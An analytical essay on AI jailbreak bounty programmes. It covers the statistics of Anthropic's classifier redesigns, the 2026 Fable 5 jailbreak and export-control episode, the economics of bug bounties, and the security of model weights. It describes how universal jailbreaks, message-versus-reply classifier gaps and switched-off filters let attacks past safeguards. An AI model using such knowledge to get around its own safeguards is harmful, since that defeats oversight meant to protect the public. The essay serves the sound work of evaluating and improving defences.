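A company can fairly report what happened. It should state how many people attacked, an estimate of the hours they spent, the version they attacked, the reward offered, and exactly what none of them managed to do. Anthropic's paper on its 2024 round comes fairly close. Readers also need to know how much ordinary traffic the system refused and how many attacks partly succeeded.

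The same round supports a more useful claim, that the safeguard can stop well-known attacks. Several famous universal jailbreaks still worked on models without classifiers, but none of them appeared among the successful attacks on the guarded system. Most novices would start with a published method, so stopping those methods helps a good deal even if an expert can devise a new one.

A company shouldn't say that its safeguard can't be broken, or apply a bounty result to a subject or product that nobody tested. Anthropic acknowledges that its 2024 test covered a chatbot with preset questions and did not settle whether the result applies to other uses. If testers outside the bounty have broken the same version, the company should say so in the main text, next to the bounty result.

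These details matter most when a company uses the result to argue that a model should stay on the market. During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said publicly that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. If that meant 3,000 hours, the upper limit under the rule of three would be one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand people trying for an hour each could find one. Officials would need to know who did the testing, on which version and with what tools to judge whether the real risk was close to that limit.

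## Did the attacks that were found lead to better safeguards?

The best-documented repair of weaknesses found by these attacks is Anthropic's second generation of classifiers, which the company described in January 2026. Anthropic published how often bounty participants broke the old design and three newer ones, what each cost to run, and how many ordinary requests each refused.

### From the attacks to a new design

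In the first-generation system, one classifier checked the user's message and another checked the model's reply without access to the message. Further testing showed that attackers could exploit this, because a reply can look harmless on its own and still be a harmful answer to a particular message.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the user's message first, then checks the reply together with that message, in batches, as the model writes it. Anthropic used the kind of classifier that already read users' messages and had it read the replies too, which took no special training.

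The attacks that exposed the weakness also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried Anthropic because it suggested that people could find others that did even less damage to the model's abilities. Without that possibility, the weakness might not have seemed worth repairing.

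The bounty may not be solely responsible for the repair, since Anthropic's paper doesn't identify who found the weakness. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers developed a sophisticated universal jailbreak, and that the company responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just patching that exploit. The restructuring sounds like the move to the exchange classifier, but Anthropic doesn't explicitly connect the two.

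The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, Anthropic built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and sends about a tenth of it to a larger one. The small classifier can have a low threshold for flagging traffic because it never refuses anything itself.

Anthropic calls the final version production-grade. Its first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the internal activity the model already produces as it writes. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score.

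### How often did people break each design?

Anthropic counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", its term for attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions at the half-detail threshold.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval for the rate | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
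| Separate classifiers (old design) | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In its announcement, Anthropic says that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts "by more than half", and the rates in the table fall by that much. But at the old design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about four successes. The exchange classifier allowed two, so the difference could easily be luck.

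Anthropic's paper gives no margins of error for these counts. The intervals in the table and the probabilities below come from a separate calculation based on its published counts. The calculation uses a Poisson distribution, which treats successes as rare, independent events. Each interval shows the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count, and all four intervals overlap.

Overlapping intervals don't settle the matter, so it's worth testing the difference directly. Suppose that the old design and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break. Each of the 15 successes against them would then have had a 226/(695 + 226) = 24.5% chance of being against the exchange classifier. The chance of two or fewer is

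0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.25.

So a classifier no better than the old pair would have done at least this well about a quarter of the time. The same test gives about 11% for the cascade and 15% for the production system. The data are compatible with a true rate for the exchange classifier anywhere from a twentieth of the old rate to about twice the old rate.

Pooling the three newer designs gives eight successes in 993,000 queries, and the probability falls to about 0.045. Of all the comparisons of the counts, this is the strongest evidence of improvement. But pooling treats three different systems as one, and trying several comparisons after seeing the data makes it more likely that one will look convincing.

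The new designs may still be better. An exchange classifier uses information the old output classifier didn't have, which is a good reason to expect it to catch more attacks. But the bounty was too small to confirm that it does. The bounty would have needed about 1.7 million queries against each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement as large as the one Anthropic reported.

### What else changed between the rounds?

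Even a larger count would have been hard to interpret, because Anthropic changed the model as well as the classifiers. The old pair of classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doubts that the switch to Opus 4 mattered much, since its earlier work had found that how hard a system is to break depends mostly on the classifiers.

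Before testing the cascade, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted money towards universal jailbreaks. A larger prize should attract more effort, which would make the later designs look worse than they are, while harder questions would make them look better. These changes don't affect the comparison between the old pair and the exchange classifier, but that comparison is based on only 15 successes.

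Success rates per query are also hard to compare across rounds, because participants in the later rounds no longer had to spend credits to send messages. If that led them to send more messages for each idea they tried, the rate would have fallen even if the classifiers were no harder to beat.

Discovery times don't have this problem, but there are very few, and they are self-reported. The four attacks that passed on every question against the old design took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100. The five high-risk attacks on the cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the only one on the production system took 30.

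Anthropic notes that the longest time to the quickest success for any of the four designs was 30 hours, so somebody must have found the other high-risk attack on the exchange classifier in less than 30 hours. The 30-hour figure is also weak evidence for the production system, because the quickest success tends to come sooner when more people are trying, and the production system received the fewest queries.

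The counts also leave out the experts outside the bounty who found universal jailbreaks for the cascade.

### Cost, refusals and old attacks

The reduction in computing is much better established than the gain in security, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on a handful of successful attacks. The production system uses 3.5% as much computing as the old pair. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, while the classifiers it described in 2025 added 23.7%.

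The size of the drop in refusals depends on which version of the old system is used as the baseline. Over a month of real traffic, Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that version is about a third. The production system also refuses slightly more than either of the intermediate designs.

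Bounty participants' attacks helped check that classifiers using less compute hadn't become obviously easier to beat, but the participants didn't discover how to reduce the compute. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change to its classifiers. This is a sensible use of a bounty, but with so few successful attacks, it would reliably detect only a large loss of security.

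Old attacks are also useful for testing. Anthropic tested its newer classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work it had never used in training. Combining a probe with a separate classifier gave the best result. The probe and the classifier tended to miss different attacks, while two separate classifiers tended to miss the same ones.

A fixed set like this allows a more consistent comparison than a new bounty round, because every classifier is tested on the same attacks. But the attacks can't be adapted to a new defence, and Anthropic's comparison left out the old pair, so it doesn't show whether the new designs are harder to beat. Anthropic warns that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit a safeguard too closely to those tests.

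Outside testing gives a hint that Anthropic's safeguards improved. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security vendor 0DIN found 130 known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. The drop from 130 to 91 isn't affected by that, but it doesn't show whether bounty reports led to the fixes.

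### What Anthropic learned about running a bounty

Anthropic also had to fix the bounty itself, and began giving participants sample questions with their scoring rubrics, including the questions it had retired. This improved the reports and made them easier to review. The samples could also teach people to tailor their answers to the grader, as some had done in 2024, though using retired questions presumably reduced that risk.

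Anthropic also clarified that a universal jailbreak must produce detailed, actionable answers to multiple questions. It still pays something for partial successes to keep people taking part. The February Risk Report lists a top reward of $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, compared with $35,000 in Anthropic's January paper and in the Effective Altruism Forum essay. The report also gives an average of more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025.

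Some people may have joined for the free access to a model. Anthropic later replaced participants' credits with access to a special version of the model, partly to prevent misuse. Its query totals count only users whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time. This excludes people who only wanted free access, but it would also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers.

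Participants get bored or discouraged when safeguards are so strong that nobody wins. In 2026, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a private bounty on Fable 5's protections against cyberattacks. It received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. To keep participants interested, Anthropic continued it as an additional engagement with hourly pay. Hourly pay also makes earnings depend much less on luck than in earlier bounties, though it makes the scheme more like ordinary contract work.

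Anthropic says in the Risk Report that it can monitor and train on everything participants try, so even failed attacks may help improve the next safeguard. It has also cut back on searching past traffic for jailbreaks because it didn't find the results actionable enough. That probably makes the company more dependent on people who report jailbreaks, although it also pays firms to watch forums and black markets.

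### Repairs that a bounty didn't prompt

The repair to Fable 5 in June 2026 was much faster. It began with the report by Amazon researchers that led to the government's restrictions, not with a bounty. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and announced it 18 days after the government's order. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

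A narrow repair like this is easy to measure, since the developer can run the same technique again and count the failures. The count is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a different technique. The exchange classifier was a broader repair, so it's much harder to tell how well it worked.

Developers can also resolve a reported weakness by deciding that the behaviour doesn't need blocking. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. By September, Anthropic was letting every user of Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocked searches of compiled programs, where it thinks attackers benefit more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 shows that the new model blocked far less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did.

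Some failures happen because a safeguard isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026 when the classifiers didn't run on those chats. Bounty participants had little chance of finding this gap because they attack the classifiers where they are switched on.

### Who publishes the results?

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a technical report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic has used bounties more in some of these and similar reports than in others.

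In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic listed its bounty among the protections for its most capable models. It cited both large-scale red teaming of earlier versions of its classifiers and newer tests of the versions it was about to release as evidence that the classifiers worked. The description of the programme in the February 2026 Risk Report gives the size of the reward and the number of active participants, but not how many jailbreaks they found. Anthropic redacted some of that description for public safety.

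The fullest account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 5 June, a public bounty with Gray Swan had received about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on only one task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would show that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill.

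Anthropic acknowledges that this test had limits. Participants in the public bounty attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. They couldn't heavily automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Only the private bounty tested Fable 5 itself, and that bounty was short and had strict entry checks.

The same card includes results from other testers. Within a few hours, a team from Britain's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. The bounty and these tests measured success differently, but someone who saw only the bounty's figures would think the safeguards were stronger than they are.

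The section on the robustness of cyber safeguards in the September card for Fable 5.1 covers internal tests and tests by contractors, but gives no bounty results. For one of the tests, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that it had trained partly on techniques from earlier contests in its Arena. The attacker got useful information for two of 200 questions, both about subjects with legitimate as well as harmful uses. So attacks from one competition can help test later models even without a new bounty.

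The other large developers are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, when the company was just launching its biology bounty for that model, so it was too early for results. In the announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI invites selected researchers to submit universal jailbreaks. Google's bounty pays nothing for getting forbidden content out of a model, so it wouldn't produce a comparable count. Gray Swan's published contests give figures for both companies' models, but for attacks on agents rather than biology jailbreaks.

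### How much should developers share?

Anthropic learns far more from its bounties than anyone else does, and it can act on a weakness before outsiders know it exists.

The January paper gave other developers a useful explanation of the general weakness in judging messages and replies separately, and described a design that addresses it. But attackers can read the paper too, and some developers may still be using the older design. Publishing after the repair protects Anthropic's users but not necessarily anyone else's, so warning other developers privately first would help.

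Bounty reports can also support research without being published. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used submissions from Anthropic's bounty, along with jailbreaks from government testers and published work, to study how much ability models lose under attack. Outside researchers had previously relied mainly on attacks from academic papers, which may differ from those experienced attackers use. Anthropic now requires participants to document how they developed each attack and has explicit terms for storing and using their data, which should make such studies easier.

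The case for publishing counts is much stronger than for publishing methods. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that 13 attacks succeeded in 695,000 queries, while a customer or regulator can use these figures to check a company's claims. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic could have worked out that the reported improvement might be due to chance.

When publication is voluntary, a company can report the rounds that went well and leave out the others. There's no evidence that Anthropic did this in September, and it may have had no new round to report. Outside reviewers have limited means of checking. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were, but it didn't test the models. A developer could remove much of the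 doubt by announcing before each round which figures it will publish.

A company could also make the figures more informative by randomly assigning participants to the old or the new safeguard, with the same questions, rewards and underlying model. It would then know whether its repair had worked. Gray Swan already hides model names in its contests, so the method is practical. However, some participants would spend time attacking the old safeguard, and the company may not want to pay for more attacks on something it plans to retire.

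## Do invitations bring attacks that would not otherwise have come?

An invitation brings new attacks when the target exists only for the contest, as with Anthropic's public demo. It is harder to tell whether an invitation also leads to attacks on products in everyday use by people who would otherwise have left them alone or wouldn't have known how to attack them.

### Four possible harms

A prize draws attention to a safeguard. Most people who respond will attack the system the organiser has put up and report what they find, which does no harm. This attention becomes a problem if some of them go on to attack the live product, or find a weakness and keep it to themselves.

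Invitations also train attackers. Participants in Anthropic's programmes could practise with instant grading or sample rubrics. They can later use the skills they gained on another company's model, so part of the harm falls on developers who never invited attacks.

A contest can spread methods to people who couldn't have found them alone. The companies have reduced this risk by moving to private bounties with non-disclosure agreements, but a tester who signs one still knows how to jailbreak a model.

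Finally, the company may be embarrassed if someone wins. This mainly hurts the company, and the public may be better off knowing about the weakness. But the embarrassment also harms the public if it discourages developers from testing or leads officials to withdraw a useful product over a minor flaw.

### When does hiding a defence help?

If keeping safeguards secret made them more secure, that would be a good reason not to invite attacks. Swire, a law professor who had worked on government computer security in the Clinton White House, modeled when secrecy does improve security. His model classifies situations by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and names each combination after a typical setting. The scheme is much older than chatbots, and this table applies it to AI examples.

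| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: how many attacks succeeded, and after how much testing | Information sharing: a working jailbreak that affects several companies |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: the fact that a chatbot refuses to help with weapons | Military: which patterns of use get an account banned |

An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), lists two things that matter besides the number of tries: whether attackers learn from each attempt, and whether they can tell others what they learned. Swire's example is a pit on a path, covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but if a friend sees it happen, everyone who comes later will walk around the pit.

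Software is usually easier to probe than a physical path. Swire imagines a program with twelve possible ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. An attacker with one copy has an 11 in 12 chance of ruining it on the first try, but an attacker with many copies can keep trying until one works, ruining five or six on average. They can then post the answer online, so others can get in without ruining any copies.

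A defender can regain some of the advantage by moving the pits between attacks, so the attackers' old map is useless. Surveillance differs from a pit because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera without learning that it exists, so Swire thinks secrecy about surveillance can keep working even against repeated attacks.

In the model, attacks on an open system also push its designers to repair it, so openness may weaken a defence at first but strengthen it later. This is the usual argument for open-source software, and also for a bounty.

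When Swire posted the 2004 paper to a security mailing list, a reader, Barry Fitzgerald, objected that it exaggerated the contrast between soldiers and open-source programmers. He argued that open-source advocates want openness about programs that people distribute, but don't object to a company keeping its own network private. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) called this a thoughtful critique and said he would consider it further. The distinction matters for AI because a developer sells access to its chatbot without distributing the classifiers. The open-source tradition therefore gives outsiders less of a claim to see them than the slogan against security through obscurity suggests.

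### Applying the model to a public chatbot

Swire's account implies that hiding the design of a public chatbot's safeguards should give little protection, because attackers can try many times, learn from the replies and share what works.

But a chatbot is easier to defend in some ways than the software in Swire's example. Attackers can't experiment on a private copy. Their attempts all run on the developer's computers, and the developer can update the classifier overnight, which is like moving the pit. Account monitoring works like the hidden camera, since a banned user may not know which message led to the ban. So it makes sense for a developer to describe how its classifiers fit together, as Anthropic did, while saying little about how it spots suspicious accounts.

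Only the developer can fix its classifier, so openness also helps the defence less than it would for open-source software, where outsiders can write the fix themselves. Telling the public about a weakness helps mainly by pressing the developer to fix it, or by warning rivals that have the same problem.

Under the model, an invitation adds little danger for a chatbot that is already attacked every day, but much more when an attacker needs to succeed only once, as in stealing an AI system's weights.

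Swire's model mostly takes the attackers as given, whereas the concern about target-painting is that an invitation increases their number. His one relevant remark suggests the opposite effect, since attackers who can see a high wall from far away may decide that it isn't worth trying. Someone who wants help with a weapon has good reason to go elsewhere, because they can use whichever company's model is easiest to jailbreak, but someone who wants a prize or a reputation is more likely to attack the strongest safeguard. Announcing that a safeguard is very strong could therefore deter the people a developer fears most while attracting hobbyists, but nobody has tested this.

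### What have software bounties done to attacks?

Researchers have studied paid bug hunting in ordinary software for much longer, and the results are mostly reassuring. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey used two years of security alert data to examine the worry that paying for flaws would leak information about them to criminals. When researchers disclosed flaws through markets that pay for them, attacks exploiting those flaws were less likely, less widespread and fewer.

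This is good evidence against the idea that payment makes leaks worse. It's weaker evidence about whether invitations bring new attacks, because the comparison begins with flaws that somebody had already found. If a market had attracted more attackers to software in general, they would have attacked the unpaid flaws too, and the comparison wouldn't show the increase. The flaws researchers choose to sell may also differ from the ones they give away.

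Publishing a method does measurable harm. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks came earlier, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, although the total number of attacks didn't change. The effect was larger when people were reporting many flaws, which suggests that attackers take advantage of busy defenders.

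If the same is true of jailbreaks, publishing one would mainly reduce the time the developer has to fix it. A contest organiser can largely avoid this by fixing the weakness before publishing anything. The finding about busy periods is less reassuring in 2026, when AI-written reports have left many security teams with more to read than they can manage.

The price of a method also seems to affect how widely criminals use it. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studied an underground market where exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, sold for between $150 and $8,000. High prices held back large-scale use, and exploits that members discussed more were more likely to appear in real attacks. The discussion may not have caused the attacks, since people talk more about exploits that work. A jailbreak posted online is free, so a contestant who publishes one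 removes whatever protection a high price would give.

The benefits of a software bounty are easier to count. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers.

| Browser | Total cost | Bounties paid | Average cost per bounty | Share of patched flaws that came from the bounty |
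|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $580,000 | 501 | About $1,160 | 28% |
| Firefox | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 | 24% |

The shares cover patched flaws that appeared in the browsers' security advisories. Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared well on cost with hiring full-time security researchers. Chrome usually paid little but occasionally paid a lot, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. Chrome got more than twice as many rewarded reports for about the same money.

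Most people who received a reward from either programme received only one. A bounty therefore reaches many people a company couldn't easily hire, who look at a product briefly and find one flaw. The figures can't show how many of them would have reported the flaw without a reward, or how many others found one and didn't report it. Browsers were also under constant attack long before their makers offered rewards, so even a large rise in interest might not have changed the danger much.

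### How often do two people find the same flaw?

A bounty is worth much more if criminals would probably have found the same flaw soon. If no criminal would ever have found it, the company has paid to remove a danger that didn't exist. It may also have created one, since criminals can learn about the flaw from the repair and attack computers whose owners haven't installed it. The value of a bounty therefore depends heavily on the rediscovery rate, the rate at which a second party independently finds a flaw.

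*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, used unusual data on more than 200 exploits for zero-days, which are flaws for which nobody has publicly released a fix. The data covered 2002 to 2016, and over half of the exploits were still unknown to the public. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given collection. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average.

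The risk was even lower over the first 90 days, at under 1%, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, though 40% of the flaws had become public by the end of the whole period. Lawfare notes that the collection was small and possibly unusual. A more basic problem is that the study counts only flaws that became public, so one that a foreign spy agency had found and used quietly would still have counted as undiscovered.

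Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate among flaws reported to software makers. They searched records of more than 2,600 flaws for cases in which different people had disclosed the same one. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

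Herr and colleagues corrected an earlier version of these figures. Some reports marked as duplicates in Google's records came from Google's own testing software, or from one person reporting the same thing several times. Removing these lowered the Chrome rate slightly.

The Harvard and RAND figures differ partly because they come from different kinds of search. RAND's data came from professionals who kept their finds secret and probably looked for flaws that others would miss. The Harvard data includes reports to bounty programmes, where many people look in the same places at the same time. That shared attention probably makes it more likely that separate people find the same flaw. Herr and colleagues mention Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, which went unnoticed for three years before two separate teams found it within days of each other.

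A rough calculation shows why the rate matters for invitations. Suppose that an invitation leads people to find some flaws, that a share k of the finders keep quiet and misuse what they found, and that attackers would otherwise have found a share r of the reported flaws. For each flaw found, the invitation adds k dangerous ones and prevents r(1 − k). It does more harm than good if

k > r / (1 + r).

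With RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7%, a bounty breaks even if about 5.4% of finders misuse the flaws they find. With Harvard's 12.7%, the break-even point is about 11.3%. If one finder in ten misused a flaw, the bounty would do harm at RAND's rate and a little good at Harvard's. Neither study measured what criminals find, and the formula treats all flaws as equally serious and the ones finders keep to themselves as permanent. But the formula shows that when rediscovery is rare, a bounty's value can depend on a fairly small number of dishonest participants.

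Nobody has published a comparable rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. In Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, each of the four largest families of attacks came from a different person. This is weak evidence that few people find the same jailbreak, because each family consisted of nearly identical texts. If two people had used the same idea in different words, their attacks would have counted as separate discoveries, even though one repair might have stopped both.

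Developers of chatbots can at least keep k low by searching their own records for successful attacks that nobody reported.

### The music industry's challenge

The best-known dispute over an invited attack began in September 2000. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, published an open letter asking people to defeat the copy-protection technologies it was considering. It offered up to $10,000 and gave them about three weeks. Most of the technologies were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording that a music player could detect.

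A team that included the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten reported defeating all four watermarks. Collecting a prize meant signing a confidentiality agreement, so the team gave up the money to publish. The letter also put off some members of the open-source community, who called for a boycott because they didn't want to help an industry whose plans they opposed.

In April 2001, shortly before the team was due to present its paper at a workshop, a lawyer for the recording industry warned that publishing it could expose the researchers to legal action. The warning relied partly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts ways of getting around copy protection. The team withdrew the paper, and the industry then said it had never intended to sue. In June the researchers went to court to establish their right to publish, and in August they presented the work at another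 conference. A federal judge dismissed their case in November.

SDMI's invitation almost certainly brought an attack that wouldn't otherwise have come then, since most of the technologies weren't yet in products on sale. But people would have attacked them after release, when the industry could no longer change the discs and players it had sold. Hearing about the weakness in 2000 was therefore useful to SDMI, though embarrassing.

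The legal threat brought the work far more publicity than a paper at a specialist workshop would have had. SDMI required secrecy only from contestants who claimed the prize money, so those willing to forgo it were free to publish. OpenAI's biology bounty avoids this gap by requiring all participants to sign a secrecy agreement before they start.

### The attack on Fable 5 that nobody invited

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days researchers at Amazon had reported a way past its safeguards to the US government. As far as is publicly known, no bounty prompted the report. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was unclear why Amazon had decided to test the model or when it first contacted Anthropic. The episode is the best recent example of an uninvited attack on a safeguard, but it isn't a clean comparison, because Anthropic had already run bounties on the model's protections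 and advertised those protections as its strongest yet.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. on Friday that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. The export control order arrived early that evening, and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time.

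The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak had exposed. Sources told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the underlying Mythos model that threatened national security. Anthropic at first mentioned only minor, known flaws, but on 30 June it conceded that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same code.

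Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, so Katie Moussouris's view carries some weight. She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic gave her the report to review, but she said in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) that the company wasn't paying her. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she wrote for Luta Security, argues that the model had done what defenders need it to do every day. The researchers had tested it on code with known flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws.

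Moussouris also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right, in that Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique almost every time but also interrupted more harmless coding work.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, calling for the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that professionals already used other models for the same work. The letter shows what many experts thought of the policy, but it isn't an independent assessment of Amazon's evidence, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

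The administration's position was more reasonable in at least one respect than its critics allowed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a broad jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given the public abilities that Anthropic had restricted to a few partners. An official told Axios that other companies' models hadn't reached that level. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the report as an isolated finding instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. But a narrow jailbreak is poor evidence that a broad one exists, and Anthropic says the order didn't give specific details of the government's concern.

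The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the government's own testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic says this judgement covered the old safeguards as well as the new ones, which would make the original order harder to justify on technical grounds.

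SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker announced a different jailbreak that same week, shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was real. Anthropic and Axios both trace the export controls to Amazon's report, so the hacker's claim should be counted separately. It also supports the point that a famous new model attracts people who want to be the first to break it, whether or not anyone offers them money.

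### What a public break costs

Anthropic's highest published reward for a universal jailbreak before the launch was $45,000. Customers then lost access to its newest model for more than two weeks because of a jailbreak that the company considered narrow and minor. On these figures, a bounty would be worth its cost even if it had only a small chance of preventing another such episode.

It isn't clear that a bounty would have prevented this incident. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so its researchers could have contacted the company without a special channel, and a reward of a few tens of thousands of dollars would hardly have mattered to them. The damage came from the report reaching the White House before the two companies and the government had agreed on how serious it was. Anthropic's proposal for a shared severity scale, which it worked on with Amazon,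 may therefore do more to prevent a repeat than a larger prize.

Anthropic's 2025 demo also failed in public. The company paid $55,000 in prizes and got some unfavourable press, but no customer lost access to anything, because it had put the safeguard on a separate system and told everyone to expect attacks. The objection that a failed public challenge looks bad should be weighed against the alternative, in which somebody breaks the live product and the company can't control when or how the news comes out.

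The episode may still make developers more cautious about inviting attacks. One person told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". If officials might withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, a company has less reason to publish the ones its bounties find.

### Has anyone measured target-painting?

No published study has isolated whether inviting attacks on AI safeguards brings attacks that would not otherwise have come. The software studies follow flaws after somebody has found them, and the Fable 5 episode has no comparison group. Both sides of the argument over whether bounties attract dangerous attackers are relying on analogy.

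Developers could get better evidence from data they already collect. Anthropic, for example, could count how many accounts on its ordinary service tried to get help with chemical weapons in the weeks before and after it announced a challenge on that subject. It would have to exclude contestants' test accounts and choose a challenge that didn't coincide with a new model, since a launch also attracts attacks. A rise that faded when the contest ended would suggest curiosity, but a lasting rise, especially among people who never reported anything, would be much more worrying.

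Even this would miss people who learned to jailbreak models in one company's contest and then used the skill on another company's product. To find them, developers would have to compare records with competitors.

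## Could the protection of model weights use similar invitations?

A developer can patch a jailbreak but can't recall stolen weights. A developer that invites attacks on its weight security therefore has to think much more carefully about what a successful attacker could take.

RAND's study of how developers could secure their weights (2024) reports that a leading model had leaked irretrievably once, and perhaps twice, in cases involving Meta and Mistral. A leak is a serious loss because weights cost far more to produce than to use. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but RAND puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

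Attackers also need to steal the weights only once. Suppose a defence stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent. A thousand attempts on a chatbot would produce about one harmful answer, which the developer could use to improve the safeguard. The same number of attempts on the weights would give attackers a 63% chance of stealing the whole model, and fixing the defence afterwards would not undo the theft.

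The strongest attackers are likely to be states and employees, and prizes don't attract either. An intelligence agency that knows a way in would gain far more by using it than by reporting it. A dishonest employee may already have access and so have no flaw to report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed about much but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

RAND lists 38 broad methods of attack in nine groups. Fifteen of the methods involve physical access, suppliers or human sources, and an online contest would test hardly any of these. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for state-backed groups, so ordinary contestants couldn't test those either, though some of the eight may be among the fifteen. RAND also warns that heavy spending on defenses against one group of attacks doesn't make up for a gap in the defenses against another. A successful contest could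 therefore leave the weights about as easy to steal as before.

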